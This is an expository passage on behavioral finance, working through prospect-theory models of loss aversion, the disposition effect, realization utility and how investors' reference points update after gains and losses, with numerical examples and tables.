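Suppose the investor with the $20 share can later choose a fair gamble of any size, as long as she can't lose more than the $20 she has left. She still measures gains and losses from $30. Her position today is then worth more than v(−10), because she can later exchange it for the best fair gamble available.

A graph of v shows which gamble that is. The value of a fair gamble with two outcomes is the height, at her current wealth, of the straight line joining the points on the curve for those outcomes. She chooses the gamble whose line is highest there. Doing this for every level of wealth traces out the concave envelope of v, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below v.

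For this investor, the envelope is a straight line from a total loss, $30 below her reference point, where v is −44.88, to a point about one cent above the reference point. Beyond that it follows v. When she is $10 behind, the envelope is −14.96, compared with −17.07 for stopping. This is the value of the best fair gamble found earlier, which leaves her with $30 or nothing. She can get the same value from small bets. If she takes fair $1 flips until she has $30 or nothing, she has the same two-thirds chance of breaking even, though she needs 200 flips on average.

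*Optimal stopping with nonlinear expectation* (2023) extends the rule to people who do not use ordinary averages. The best attainable value is again the lowest of a family of curves above the payoff, but it need not be concave. Where the value is above the payoff, the person continues until reaching one end of an interval.

At any earlier date, the envelope replaces v in the investor's calculations. This changes how she responds to a fair flip:

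- If she is $10 behind, she is indifferent to fair flips for up to about $10, because the envelope is straight over that range. In a single choice, she strictly preferred them to stopping.
- She refuses a $15 flip, which is now worth −16.64 against −14.96 for waiting. In a single choice, she just accepted it.
- If she is at her reference point with $30 to lose, a $1 loss costs her 1.50 instead of 2.25. She still refuses a fair $1 flip, but someone who ignored her later opportunities would estimate her loss aversion at 1.5. For a $10 flip, the estimate would be 1.97.

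The envelope is concave, so by Jensen's inequality no fair gamble can improve on it. She therefore loses nothing by waiting, and she strictly prefers to take a fair gamble only at the last opportunity. If she shows no enthusiasm for a coin flip early in a session, an experimenter can't conclude that she has adapted to her loss. Imas avoided this problem by comparing bets in the last of his four rounds.

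The full effect occurs only if later gambles are fair, carry no fees and can be as large as she likes. With small stakes, fees or an early deadline, the value of waiting lies between v and the envelope. Her possible losses must also be limited, because otherwise the problem is ill-posed in Jin and Zhou's sense.

### The disposition effect

Investors tend to sell stocks that have risen since purchase more readily than stocks that have fallen. *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?* (Odean, 1998) measured this disposition effect using the trading records of 10,000 accounts at a large discount brokerage from 1987 to 1993. On each day that an investor sold a stock, Odean compared the price of every stock in the account with its average purchase price. He counted a stock above its purchase price as a realized gain if the investor sold it and a paper gain if the investor kept it, and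 he classified losses the same way.

Investors realized 14.8% of the gains they could have taken and 9.8% of the losses, so they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a stock that was up as one that was down.

If investors had known something about future returns, the stocks they sold should have done worse than the ones they kept. Instead, the winners they sold returned 3.4% more over the following year than the losers they held. Taxes should also have encouraged them to sell losers, because a realized loss can offset taxable gains. But Barberis and Xiong note in their account of Odean's results that investors realized losses at a higher rate than gains only in December. The effect remained when Odean looked only at sales of entire holdings, which investors are unlikely to make just to rebalance a portfolio. It also remained when he looked only at stocks priced above $10, where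 trading costs differ little between winners and losers.

The usual prospect-theory explanation applies the one-period calculation to each stock. Suppose an investor bought at $30, measures gains and losses from that price, and expects the stock to rise or fall by $5 next with equal probability. If the price is now $20, she holds, as before. If it is $40, selling is worth 7.59 and holding is worth ½ × (10.84 + 4.12) = 7.48, so she sells. Her choices differ because the value curve is convex for losses and concave for gains.

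Ingersoll and Jin (2012), in *Realization Utility with Reference-Dependent Preferences*, object that an investor who repeats this reasoning every period never sells at a loss, yet Odean's investors realized almost a tenth of the losses available to them.

### Why did she buy the stock?

Another problem with the example is that a loss-averse investor whose reference point was $30 would not have bought a share for $30 if its price was equally likely to rise or fall by $5. Barberis and Xiong based their 2006 objection on this. They argued that the usual explanation begins after the purchase, but a loss-averse buyer must have expected a high return, and that expectation changes what she does next.

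In their example, a share bought for $50 either rises by $10 or falls by $5 in each of two periods, with equal chances. The investor counts her total profit at the end.

If the share rises to $60, she increases her holding to about two shares. If the price then falls by $5, her result is $10 − 2 × $5 = 0, so she has risked exactly her gain. If the share instead falls to $45, she reduces her holding to about half a share. A $10 rise then brings her back to −$5 + ½ × $10 = 0. She buys after a gain and sells after a loss, which is the reverse of the disposition effect.

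The shape of v explains this behavior. With an exponent of 0.88, the curve is almost straight over gains, so she is willing to risk a gain on a stock with a high expected return. She stops adding shares at the point where a fall would put her below the reference point, because losses count more than twice as much as gains. After a loss, she takes only enough risk to have a chance of breaking even, because gains beyond that point count for much less. The stock's rises are larger than its falls, so she is further from the reference point after a gain than after a loss, and must hold more shares for the next price move to bring her back to it.

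Maximizing the 1992 value function exactly gives 1.98 shares after the gain and 0.85 after the loss, so half a share is only a rough figure. She buys the first share only because she can adjust her holding in the second period. Owning it for one period alone would be worth −0.84 to her, but with the chance to adjust, it is worth +1.76.

Barberis and Xiong solved the problem for any number of trading periods in a year. In one of their cases, a $40 stock has an expected annual return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and the investor can lose at most $40. With two periods, she starts with 4.0 shares, bought partly with borrowed money, and moves to 5.05 after a gain or 3.06 after a loss. She always ends the year either above her reference point or with the full $40 lost. She avoids moderate losses for the same reason that the concave envelope skips over them.

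Barberis and Xiong then simulated 10,000 such investors, each with four stocks, and applied Odean's method to their trades. With two trading periods, the investors always showed the reverse of the disposition effect. With 12, they showed the reverse in about half of the cases reported. The disposition effect appeared when there were many periods and the expected return was low. More chances to trade smooth out the kink in the value function v, so an investor will buy a stock that offers only a small expected return. Once she has a gain on it, that small expected return no longer justifies risking the whole gain.

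Their result depends heavily on the exponent α. In the two-period case with a 10% expected return, the disposition effect reappears once α falls below 0.77, but changing λ between 1.25 and 2.4 doesn't change the investor's holdings. Imai and colleagues' average exponents for gains and losses are both below 0.77. Prospect theory with recent parameter estimates may therefore predict the disposition effect in a case where the 1992 estimates predict its opposite.

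The model's predictions also depend on the investor being able to buy and sell in any quantity. After the $50 share has fallen by $5, keeping the whole share is worth −6.47, almost the same as the −6.46 she gets from the best holding of 0.85. Selling everything is worth −9.27. If she must sell all or nothing, she keeps the share after a loss. She also keeps it after a gain, when holding is worth 9.04 and selling 7.59, so the model predicts no sales. Many investors do sell their whole position at once. Ingersoll and Jin cite a study by Feng and Seasholes in which investors at a large Chinese brokerage sold their full position in about 80% of sales.

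### Utility from selling

One reply is that investors feel a gain or loss when they sell. In the 2009 journal version of their paper, Barberis and Xiong compared a model in which investors care about annual gains and losses with one in which they care about realized gains and losses, and found that the second predicted the disposition effect more reliably.

Barberis and Xiong developed the idea in a separate model in *Realization Utility* (2008). They suggest that people remember their investments as episodes, such as buying a house for $260,000 and selling it for $320,000. An investor in their model receives a burst of utility at each sale, equal to her gain or loss after trading costs. She discounts future utility and occasionally has to sell because she needs the money.

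This investor sells voluntarily only when the price has risen far enough above what she paid. She puts off selling losers because a later loss hurts less in today's terms. As a result, she can like risk even though her utility is linear. If she discounts the future at 8% a year and can take a gain now but postpone an equal loss for ten years, the loss counts for only 46% of its size. An even chance of gaining or losing $10 is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 4.63 = 2.7 to her, and the same gamble for $20 is worth twice as much.

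The model also allows another explanation of Gneezy's finding that people were most willing to sell at a past peak. Suppose a stock rises to $45, falls and then rises again. Investors who planned to sell at $45 or below have already sold, so few sell until the price passes $45 and reaches the remaining investors' targets. Sales would then cluster just above the old peak, even though every investor's reference point is still the price she paid.

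However, a model in which investors never choose to sell at a loss can't explain all the losses that people realize. Ingersoll and Jin made utility S-shaped, as in prospect theory. In their model, selling a losing investment has a benefit, because the investor reinvests the money and measures her next gain from the new purchase price. Diminishing sensitivity limits how much the sale hurts, since one large loss is less painful than many small losses that add up to the same amount.

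Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how curved the value function is. With an exponent of 0.5 and a λ of 2.25, the values of twenty separate $1 gains add up to 20, while a single $20 loss has a value of −10.1. With an exponent of 0.88, the gains still add up to 20, but the loss has a value of −31.4. Ingersoll and Jin used a modified form of the 1992 function to reproduce the size of the gains and losses in Odean's data.

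In those data, 54% of completed trades ended in a gain, with an average gain of 28% and an average loss of 23%. If investors sell when a stock has gained 28% or lost 23%, Ingersoll and Jin's model predicts that 58% of sales will be gains. It also predicts that investors will realize 14% of their available gains and 11% of their available losses, close to the 15% and 10% in the data. The close fit supports the rule of selling at one price above the purchase price and one below it. It is weaker evidence about the utility function, because Ingersoll and Jin took the two selling prices from the same data. The fit also depends on stock prices rising on average, since a stock whose price followed a fair gamble would gain 28% before losing 23% only 45% of the time.

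Dai, Qin and Wang (2023), in *Dynamic Trading with Realization Utility*, add a second mental account, a trading budget that covers all of the investor's stocks, and allow prices to drop suddenly. In their example, Andrew puts $10 of his $100 budget into a stock that loses 90%. He still has $91 to trade with, so he sells and starts again. Brian puts in $80 of his $100 and also loses 90%, which leaves him with $28. Selling would be too painful, so he waits. If the stock recovers until his loss on it is 75%, he has $40 and sells.

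By this account, keeping some savings makes an investor more willing to realize losses, and borrowing makes her less willing. The earlier models could not make this prediction because the investor in them had to put all the proceeds of a sale into the next stock. Dai and colleagues point to supporting evidence from Heimer and Imas, who found that access to borrowed money strengthened the disposition effect because investors held on to their losses more but realized gains at the same rate.

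If people enjoy realizing gains and dislike realizing losses, their chance of selling might jump as a stock moves from a small loss to a small gain. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found little evidence of such a jump and concluded that their findings gave no clear sign that a preference for realizing gains helps explain trading. But this result doesn't count equally against every version of the theory, because investors who wait for a gain of 28%, as in Ingersoll and Jin's calibration, would have no reason to sell just above the purchase price.

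### Expected gains as the reference point

*The Disposition Effect and Expectations as Reference Point* (Meng, 2010) keeps the assumption that investors care about total gains and losses but bases the reference point on their expectations. Someone who buys a stock usually expects it to rise, so her reference point may be above the purchase price. Meng and Xi Weng later developed this explanation, which relies on loss aversion alone, without diminishing sensitivity.

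Suppose an investor paid $50 for a share and expected it to reach $55. The price will next either rise by $6 or fall by $5, with equal probability. Let λ = 2.25 and α = 1.

| Current price | Reference point | Value of selling | Value of holding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $57 | $55 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Sells |
| $43 | $55 | −27.0 | −25.9 | Holds |
| $57 | $50 | 7.0 | 7.5 | Holds |
| $43 | $50 | −15.8 | −14.6 | Holds |

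At $57, a fall would take the price below the $55 she expected, so loss aversion makes her sell. At $43, both possible next prices are below $55, so loss aversion doesn't affect her choice and she holds for the small positive return. If her reference point is $50 instead, the next move can't cross it from either price, so she holds in both cases.

Meng's model therefore predicts that investors will be most likely to sell when the price is near the reference point and more likely to hold when it is far away in either direction. Using Odean's brokerage data, she found this V-shaped pattern of holding for a large majority of investors, with the lowest point at a gain of 5.5%. Over the average holding period, the stock market returned 5.9% during the years she studied and 4.8% in the five years before, so 5.5% is a plausible expectation. The lowest point was at 1.8% for frequent traders and 10.3%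 for infrequent ones, who hold stocks longer and should expect larger gains.

Ben-David and Hirshleifer also found a V-shaped pattern, but in the probability of selling. In their data, investors were least likely to sell near the purchase price, and among recently bought stocks they were much more likely to sell big losers than small ones. The two patterns are hard to reconcile, although the difference may be related to how long investors had held the stocks. Meng expected and found a less regular pattern among infrequent traders. Her main model takes the initial purchase as given and requires only a positive expected return, a weaker condition than the one Barberis and Xiong derived from the decision to buy.

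### Giving up on a poor investment

In *Prospect Theory, Liquidation, and the Disposition Effect*, Henderson (2012) treats the sale as an optimal stopping problem. The investor chooses when to sell an asset whose price fluctuates, and receives prospect-theory utility from the gain or loss. Henderson leaves out probability weighting, so the standard methods apply. Under the 1992 preferences, investors realize gains at a higher rate than losses. But they also sell at a loss if the asset has a low enough Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return minus the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of its return.

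Poor odds can make an investor give up on recovering a loss. For example, an investor in a casino is $10 behind and has $20 left. At American roulette, a bet on red pays even money and wins with a probability of 18/38. A single $10 bet has a value of −16.5 to her, compared with −17.1 for stopping, so she takes it despite the casino's advantage. If the casino allows only $1 bets, her chance of winning back $10 before losing her last $20 is 32%, compared with 67% in a fair game. Betting until one of these happens has a value of −30.5, so she does better to stop.

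The difference comes from the total amount she stakes, because each extra dollar costs her about five cents on average at roulette but nothing in a fair game. In *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, Hu and Zhou (2026) found the same caution in a model with probability weighting. Their gamblers quit after smaller losses than they would in a fair game, and refuse to play if the odds are bad enough.

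### How often the investor counts

All these predictions depend on when the investor adds up her results. In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The chance of losing money overall on a hundred of them is about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson argued by backward induction that the colleague was inconsistent. If the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach, he would refuse the hundredth bet after playing 99. Knowing this, he would treat the offer as one of 99 bets, and would refuse the last of those too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet, so he would refuse them all.

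This argument does not apply to prospect theory with a fixed reference point, because the investor does not refuse the bet at every level of wealth. She refuses a single bet at her reference point, where it is worth −11.8 under the 1992 value function. If she has won $200, another bet is worth 126.2 and stopping is worth 105.9. If she has lost $100, another bet is worth −90.4 and stopping is worth −129.5. She therefore accepts the second bet in either case, and two bets together are worth +17.9. If she instead judged the result of each bet separately, two bets would be worth −23.6.

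Benartzi and Thaler (1995), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, used this idea to explain why investors have demanded such high returns to hold stocks instead of bonds. The evaluation period is the length of time over which an investor adds up gains and losses before judging them. Stocks are more likely to lose money over a month than over a decade, so they look worse to a loss-averse investor who evaluates them often. Using the 1992 preferences and US returns since 1926, they found that an investor would be indifferent between stocks and bonds if she evaluated them about once a year.

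A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the annual return on stocks minus that on bonds is normally distributed, with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 20%. Stocks then do worse than bonds in about 46% of months, 36% of years and 13% of decades. With a λ of 2.25 and no diminishing sensitivity, an investor is indifferent between them if she evaluates her returns about every ten months. She prefers bonds if she evaluates them more often than that, and stocks if less often.

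A short evaluation period does not by itself make someone cautious after a loss. Counting gains and losses after each $5 move makes the investor unwilling to hold her $20 share only if she also resets her reference point to the latest price.

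## Letting the reference point move between periods

An investor who has lost the first of two fair $1 flips takes the second if her reference point has stayed at her starting wealth. Suppose instead that she has adapted to a share θ of the loss by the time she decides. Her unadapted loss is then 1 − θ dollars, and she accepts a fair flip for up to 1.505 times that amount, so she takes the second flip only if

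1.505(1 − θ) ≥ 1

She flips again only if θ is below 0.336, meaning that she has adapted to less than about a third of the loss. At the average rate of 0.42 from the questionnaires, she would stop. The more recent averages for λ and α put the limit at about four times the unadapted loss, so with those she would flip again unless she had adapted to more than about three-quarters of the loss.

Suppose she adapts to half of the loss, so her reference point is now 50 cents below her starting wealth. Stopping is worth v(−0.50) = −1.22 and flipping again is worth ½v(0.50) + ½v(−1.50) = −1.34, so she stops. But before the first flip, when her reference point was her starting wealth, she planned to continue after a loss, because flipping again was worth −2.07 and stopping −2.25. She is time-inconsistent only after a loss, because after a win she stops as planned, wherever her reference point is.

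### Planning for a reference point that will move

With these two flips, the inconsistency does little harm, because she refuses to start under either plan. It matters more if the first flip is a better bet, such as one that wins $2.40 or loses $1, while the second flip stays at $1. Each investor in the table adapts by half to the result of the first flip, but their expectations differ.

| What she expects | Plan after a loss | Choice after a loss | Value of starting | Starts? |
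|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Flip again | Stop | +0.045 | Yes |
| Adaptation by half, but she judges results from today's wealth | Stop | Stop | −0.045 | No |
| Adaptation by half, and she judges results from her later reference point | Stop | Stop | −0.024 | No |

The first investor starts only because she expects to take the second flip, but then she doesn't take it. Economists call her naive, and they use "sophisticated" for an investor who foresees that her preferences will change.

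The investor in the second row knows what she will do and dislikes it. If she could bind herself to flip again after a loss, starting would be worth +0.045 to her. Hu and Zhou call a gambler precommitted if she makes the best plan at the start and follows it whatever she later prefers. In their 2026 model, however, the reference point stays at initial wealth.

The investor in the third row has no reason to commit herself in advance, because she already judges the second flip by the standard she will use when she reaches it. *Who Are I* (2021), a review of time inconsistency, calls later preferences time-consistent if the plan that was best at the start remains best at every later date. Her preferences meet that condition even though her reference point moves.

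When a gamble is better than fair, adapting to a gain can also make an investor abandon her plan. An investor offered two of Samuelson's bets, each to win $200 or lose $100, plans to take the second whatever happens on the first if her reference point is fixed. But if her reference point moves, she refuses the second bet after a win when she has adapted to more than about 72% of the gain, and after a loss when she has adapted to more than about 86% of the loss. If she adapts completely, she treats the second bet as a single bet, which she refuses. An investor who foresees complete adaptation therefore refuses both bets, as Samuelson thought his colleague should.

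### What each update starts from

A modeler must also decide whether the new reference point builds on the last one. In the rule drawn from the questionnaires it does, which makes that rule recursive:

R_t = R_{t−1} + θ(W_t − R_{t−1})

Here W_t is wealth, or the price of the share, in period t. A nonrecursive rule starts afresh from past wealth each time, for example from wealth at the beginning:

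R_t = W_0 + θ(W_t − W_0)

The two rules agree after one period and then diverge. Suppose the share has fallen from $30 to $20 and stays there, it could next rise or fall by $5, and the investor's rate of adaptation is 0.42 a month. Under the nonrecursive rule, her unadapted loss remains $5.80, and she holds for as long as the price stays at $20. Under the recursive rule, the loss is $5.80 after one month, $3.36 after two and $1.95 after three. By the third month, the largest fair coin flip she accepts is for $2.94 either way, which is less than the $5 she faces, so she sells.

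The recursive rule's results also depend on the length of a period. If the modeler divides the month into four weeks but keeps the rate at 0.42, only 11% of the loss remains after a month, and the investor sells in the third week instead of the third month. The weekly rate that matches 0.42 a month is about 0.13. The nonrecursive rule avoids this problem only by assuming that she never gets more used to a loss than she was at first.

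A reference point that moves independently of the investor's results is easier to handle. Jin and Zhou gave the example of someone who must buy back a stock in a month to cover a short position, and who measures gains and losses against the stock's price at that time. In the market they assumed, she can hold a portfolio that will be worth exactly that price and treat the rest of her wealth as her gain or loss. They thought it plausible that investors update their reference points, but in 2007 they left open the case in which updating is part of the decision.

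### A V-shaped holding

In *Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2015) found that an investor's stock holding is V-shaped in her earlier results, so it rises with the size of a past gain or loss. The two arms of the V have different slopes, which depend directly on how far the reference point shifts after a gain and after a loss.

A single bet shows where such a V comes from. Suppose each dollar staked wins $1.20 or is lost, with equal chances, and the investor has a λ of 2.25 and no diminishing sensitivity. By the same reasoning as in the die lottery, if she is ahead of her reference point, she stakes exactly the amount she is ahead. If she is behind, she stakes just enough for a win to bring her back to her reference point, which is the amount she is behind divided by 1.2. If she is exactly at her reference point, she stakes nothing.

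If the investor's reference point doesn't adapt, she stakes $100 after winning $100 and $83 after losing $100. If it adapts at the questionnaire rates of 0.71 for gains and 0.42 for losses, she stakes $29 after the win and $48 after the loss. Because she adapts more slowly to losses, her stake now rises more steeply with the size of a prior loss than with the size of a prior gain.

Shi and colleagues suggest that adaptation can help account for the house-money, break-even and disposition effects. In the example, a past gain and a past loss each raise the stake, so one model can accommodate both the house-money and break-even effects. But someone free to choose the two rates can make either effect the stronger one. The model makes a firm prediction only if the rates come from another source, such as the questionnaires.

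The V also depends on simplifying assumptions. In *Multi-period portfolio choice under loss aversion with dynamic reference point*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that its slopes are constant only if returns are independent over time and the investor has no diminishing sensitivity. If past returns help predict future ones, the slopes depend on the history of returns and the holding no longer follows a simple V. In their simulations, predictable returns and a little diminishing sensitivity could strengthen the disposition effect.

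### Foresight and staying in the market

The updating rule can also determine whether an investor keeps any stock. *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point* (Strub and Li, 2020) compares strategies for a loss-averse investor who trades repeatedly. A university summary, SUSTech's *Moris Simon Strub's paper published by Operations Research* (2020), lists five. In one, the investor fixes a plan at the start. In two, the investor foresees how the reference point will move, with recursive updating in one and without it in the other. In the other two, the investor doesn't foresee this, so in every period they make the best plan for their current reference point and carry out only its first step.

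When trading was frequent, four of the five investors soon moved all their money into the risk-free asset and left it there. The only one who held stocks throughout did not foresee that the reference point would move and updated it nonrecursively. Strub and Li concluded that only this combination predicts realistic behavior.

The bet from the last example suggests why. Suppose an investor began with $100 and now has $110. Her reference point moves halfway to her current wealth, and she treats each bet as her last. She stakes her remaining gain and loses.

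| Reference point | Before the bet | Stake | Wealth after losing | Reference point after losing | Next stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $100 | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Recursive | $105 | $5 | $105 | $105 | $0 |
| Nonrecursive | $105 | $5 | $105 | $102.50 | $2.50 |

With a fixed or recursive reference point, the first loss puts her exactly at the bottom of the V, where she stakes nothing. Her wealth then stops changing, so she never bets again. An investor who starts with a loss likewise stops the first time she wins. Each bet has an even chance of being the last, so trading more often makes such investors stop sooner, and fewer than one in a thousand would still be betting after ten more bets.

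Nonrecursive updating keeps her in the market because her reference point moves back toward $100 when she loses, which makes her time-inconsistent. By the standard she used at $110, she should stop at $105. But once there, she measures from $102.50, finds that she is still ahead, and bets again.

Foresight would remove it. If she counts her final result from the reference point she will have at the end, her gain is

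W_T − R_T = (1 − θ)(W_T − W_0)

This is a constant fraction of her gain over her starting wealth. Under the power value function, multiplying all gains and losses by the same fraction doesn't change any choice, so she behaves as if her reference point were fixed, as in the first row.

These calculations support Strub and Li's result for investors who care only about gains and losses in wealth. They are weaker evidence that real investors are naive, because people may stay in the stock market for other reasons. In *Consumption and Portfolio Choice under Loss Aversion and Endogenous Updating*, van Bilsen, Laeven and Nijman (2019) describe an investor who foresees that her reference point will move recursively and never leaves the stock market. Some direct evidence on people's plans also counts against naivety.

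Deng and Pirvu (2016) report in *Multi-period investment strategies under Cumulative Prospect Theory* that the nonrecursive, unforeseen case also includes the disposition effect. This is a second point in its favor, though other models already covered produce the same effect with a fixed reference point.

### Faster adaptation to gains than to losses

In a single choice, adapting to a loss makes an investor more willing to sell. He and Yang (2019), in *Realization utility with adaptive reference points*, found the opposite for an investor who trades repeatedly and receives utility from her gains and losses when she sells. Her reference point adapts more to gains than to losses. Compared with an investor whose reference point doesn't adapt, she is more reluctant to sell at a loss and, by Odean's measures, realizes a higher percentage of her gains and a lower percentage of her losses.

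The difference between the two rates probably explains this. At the questionnaire rates, she feels 29% of each gain and 58% of each loss when she sells. Compared with equal price changes, her losses then weigh

2.25 × (0.58/0.29)^0.88 = 4.1

times as much as her gains. Adaptation takes more away from the future gain on her next stock than from the loss on the one she sells, so selling a loser looks worse. An observer who assumed that she still counted from the purchase price would conclude that she was unusually loss averse.

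He and Yang also found that an investor who cares more about realized gains and losses, relative to her final wealth, trades more often. She realizes a lower percentage of her gains and a higher percentage of her losses, which weakens the disposition effect.

Other kinds of adjustment can hide loss aversion. *How Endogenization of the Reference Point Affects Loss Aversion* (He and Strub, 2022) studies investors whose reference points partly depend on their own decisions. These investors appear less loss averse, and the effect is stronger the longer they have to think about a decision. He and Strub conclude that a person's loss aversion is hard to measure separately from her reference point, and that this might explain why experienced people appear less loss averse than expected in some settings. An estimate of λ from trading records therefore depends on how the reference point is assumed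 to update.

### Consumption and delayed cuts

Van Bilsen and colleagues count gains and losses in what a person consumes each year instead of in her wealth. If c is her rate of consumption and R the level she compares it with, R changes over time at the rate

dR/dt = b·c − a·R

With a and b both set to 0.3 a year, the investor's reference point, R, is a weighted average of her past consumption. If she moves to a new level of consumption and stays there, R moves halfway to that level in about 2.3 years. She foresees this, so she knows that spending more now will make later spending feel like less.

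After a bad year in the stock market, an investor whose reference point depends on her past consumption puts off cutting her spending. A cut today is measured against a reference point that still reflects her old habits, while a cut in ten years will be measured against a lower one. Van Bilsen and colleagues calculated the effect of losing 10% of total wealth, including future earnings, at age 45. Under the standard model, in which people have no reference point, consumption drops by 10% at every later age. A loss-averse person whose wealth is just enough to pay for her reference level of consumption cuts much less than 10% at first and more than 10% between 68 and 85.

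The share of the investor's wealth in stocks is roughly U-shaped in past returns. It is low when she can just afford her reference level, because a small loss would put her below it, and usually higher when returns have been very good or very bad. The rise after bad returns does not require a value function that is convex for losses. Van Bilsen and colleagues found a clear rise with a concave one, with an exponent of 1.3, because taking risk gave the investor a better chance of future gains. When the function was slightly convex, with an exponent of 0.95, she instead accepted the largest drop in consumption that the model allowed whenever returns were bad enough, and kept much of her wealth in the risk-free asset to pay for her remaining consumption.

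A moving reference point makes an investor take more risk overall than a constant one, because her reference level will fall if she has to consume less. She also reduces her stock holdings as she ages and has less time to spread out a loss. Ye, Jin and Ma (2026), cited in *Behavioral Participating Insurance* (2026), use a similar model to study investment in pension plans, with reference points that depend on the path of past results.

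Expectations can produce the same delay. In Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2008), people gain or lose utility when they change their beliefs about present and future consumption, and news about present consumption affects them more. They therefore spend all of a small unexpected gain in wealth now, but postpone the entire cut in consumption after a small unexpected loss. Although they foresee these reactions and consider only plans they will carry out, they may still spend more in the first period than they would under the best plan they could commit to.

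Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the reference point adjusts completely by the next period. An investor who loses money judges outcomes against her old expectations for the rest of that period, and by the next she has adapted to the whole loss. The length the modeler chooses for a period, such as an hour, a day or a year, can therefore determine whether the theory predicts risk-seeking after a loss.

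Pagel used expectations of this kind to explain stock returns. The investor in her model postpones unexpected cuts in consumption so that the reference point can fall first. This helped the model match the high average return on stocks and its variation over time, but it also made the risk-free interest rate vary far more than it does in reality. Pagel's changes to address this included letting people update their beliefs slowly.

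### When a loss raises loss aversion

Barberis and colleagues predict that investors become more averse to risk after a loss. In their model, an investor measures each year's gain or loss against the value of her stocks at the start of the year plus a year's interest, so this reference point moves every year. She also remembers a benchmark, such as an average of past prices, that adjusts slowly. When her stocks have fallen below the benchmark, a further loss hurts more, so she takes less risk.

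Let z be the benchmark divided by the current value of her stocks, so that z is above 1 after losses. Her loss aversion is then

λ(z) = λ + m(z − 1)

where m is positive. In their example, her stocks are worth $100, her benchmark is $110, λ is 2, m is 3 and the interest rate is zero. A fall to $90 hurts as much as $23 of forgone gains, instead of $20 for someone with no earlier loss. After earlier gains, part of a loss hurts less. If her benchmark is $90 and her stocks fall from $100 to $80, the first $10 counts once and the second $10 twice, for a total of 30 instead of 40.

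The benchmark follows the rule

z_{t+1} = η · z_t · (R̄/R_{t+1}) + (1 − η)

Here R_{t+1} is the year's return on the stock, as a multiple of its starting value, and R̄ is a constant close to the average return. If η is 0, the investor forgets earlier results at once. If η is 0.9, their effect halves in 6.6 years, and if it is 0.8, in 3.1 years.

Suppose the investor remembers a price of $24 for the share that now stands at $20. If $24 is her reference point, as in the earlier models, she has an unadapted loss of $4 and accepts a fair flip for up to about $6. If $24 is only her benchmark, then z is 1.2, and with a λ of 2.25 and m of 3 her loss aversion rises to 2.85. She refuses every fair flip and wants to win $2.85 for each dollar risked, up from $2.25. The remembered price therefore changes her loss aversion in this model, rather than the point from which she measures gains and losses.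 Barberis and colleagues also leave out diminishing sensitivity, so their investor's value function has no convex section that could make her seek risk.

They based their choice on Thaler and Johnson's finding that most people avoided further risk after a loss. They argued that this contradicts only the assumption that people add the results of successive gambles, not prospect theory itself. Someone who added up many years of results would in effect be valuing her total wealth, which prospect theory was meant to avoid. They acknowledged Thaler and Johnson's break-even effect but found no workable way to include it in their model. So the model may predict caution in just those cases where an investor has a good chance of recovering her loss.

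Their investor foresees changes in both her reference point and her loss aversion. One could object that if she knows she will soon measure gains and losses from the lower price, she has no reason to fear the loss now. Barberis and colleagues cite Levy and Wiener's answer that moving the reference point means accepting the loss, and that accepting it hurts. If so, the pain comes from updating the reference point, and the third investor in the earlier table ignores this pain when she expects to feel only half of each loss.

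The model fits the stock market as a whole well. When prices fall, investors become more loss averse, which pushes prices down further than the news about dividends would justify. This produces high average returns, large price swings and some predictability. Without the effect of earlier gains and losses, Barberis and colleagues could no longer produce a substantial premium for holding stocks. But these findings concern prices in a market where investors must together hold all the shares, and they do not show how any one person responds to a loss.

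### Telling the updating rules apart

A loss-averse investor refuses a fair flip whether her loss aversion has risen or she has adapted completely, so a favorable bet distinguishes the two better. If we ignore diminishing sensitivity, the investor is barely willing, before her loss, to accept an even chance of winning $2.25 or losing $1. After the loss, she still accepts this bet if she has adapted completely, but requires a larger possible gain if her loss aversion has risen. If her reference point has lagged and she has at least $1.25 to recover, she takes any bet that has a positive average gain and can't carry her past that point.

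The timing of a loss can help distinguish recursive from nonrecursive updating. Suppose two investors bought a share at $30 and it is now worth $20, but one saw it fall two months ago and the other last month. The price could next rise or fall by $6. Under the recursive rule with a monthly rate of 0.42, the first investor has an unadapted loss of $3.36 and sells, while the second has one of $5.80 and holds. Under the nonrecursive rule, both have an unadapted loss of $5.80 and hold. If the date of the fall doesn't affect whether people sell, a recursive model misdescribes how the reference point updates, even if it fits the average rate of selling.

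Complete adaptation also affects how much investors choose to hold. To obtain a time-consistent strategy with probability weighting, Deng and Pirvu counted only the gain or loss made in the last period, as if the reference point had moved to the investor's wealth at the start of that period. The value of a position is then its size raised to the power α, multiplied by a number that depends only on the stock. If the number is positive, the investor takes the largest position allowed, and if it is negative for both buying and selling short, she takes none. Earlier losses affect her only by reducing the wealth on which the limit depends. Evidence that investors take moderate positions that change with past gains and losses would count against such a model.

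## Comparing investors' plans with what they do after losing

A multi-period model predicts both what an investor plans to do after a loss and what she does after the loss occurs. In the last set of models, the two differed because her reference point moved. Probability weighting can make them differ even if her reference point stays at her starting wealth.

The economist Nicholas Barberis used this idea in 2012 to explain why people gamble in casinos. His gambler can take a series of fair bets of the same size and leave after any of them. Each bet has no skewness, but her choice of when to leave can skew the overall result. Under a loss-exit plan, she stops early if she loses and plays on if she wins, so she will probably lose a little but has a small chance of winning a lot. The overall gamble is still fair, but it resembles a lottery ticket, and probability weighting makes the small chance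 of a large win attractive. A gain-exit plan has the opposite skewness.

### Two flips with weighted probabilities

This example uses the same two fair $1 flips, with the reference point fixed at the investor's starting wealth. α is 0.88 as before, and the weighting exponent is 0.65 for both gains and losses, midway between the 1992 medians. This exponent gives an even chance a weight of 0.439 and a one-in-four chance a weight of 0.293. Two flips allow little skewness, so the example needs a low λ of 1.2.

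| Plan | Final results and their probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Don't play | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Flip once and stop | +1 (½), −1 (½) | −0.088 |
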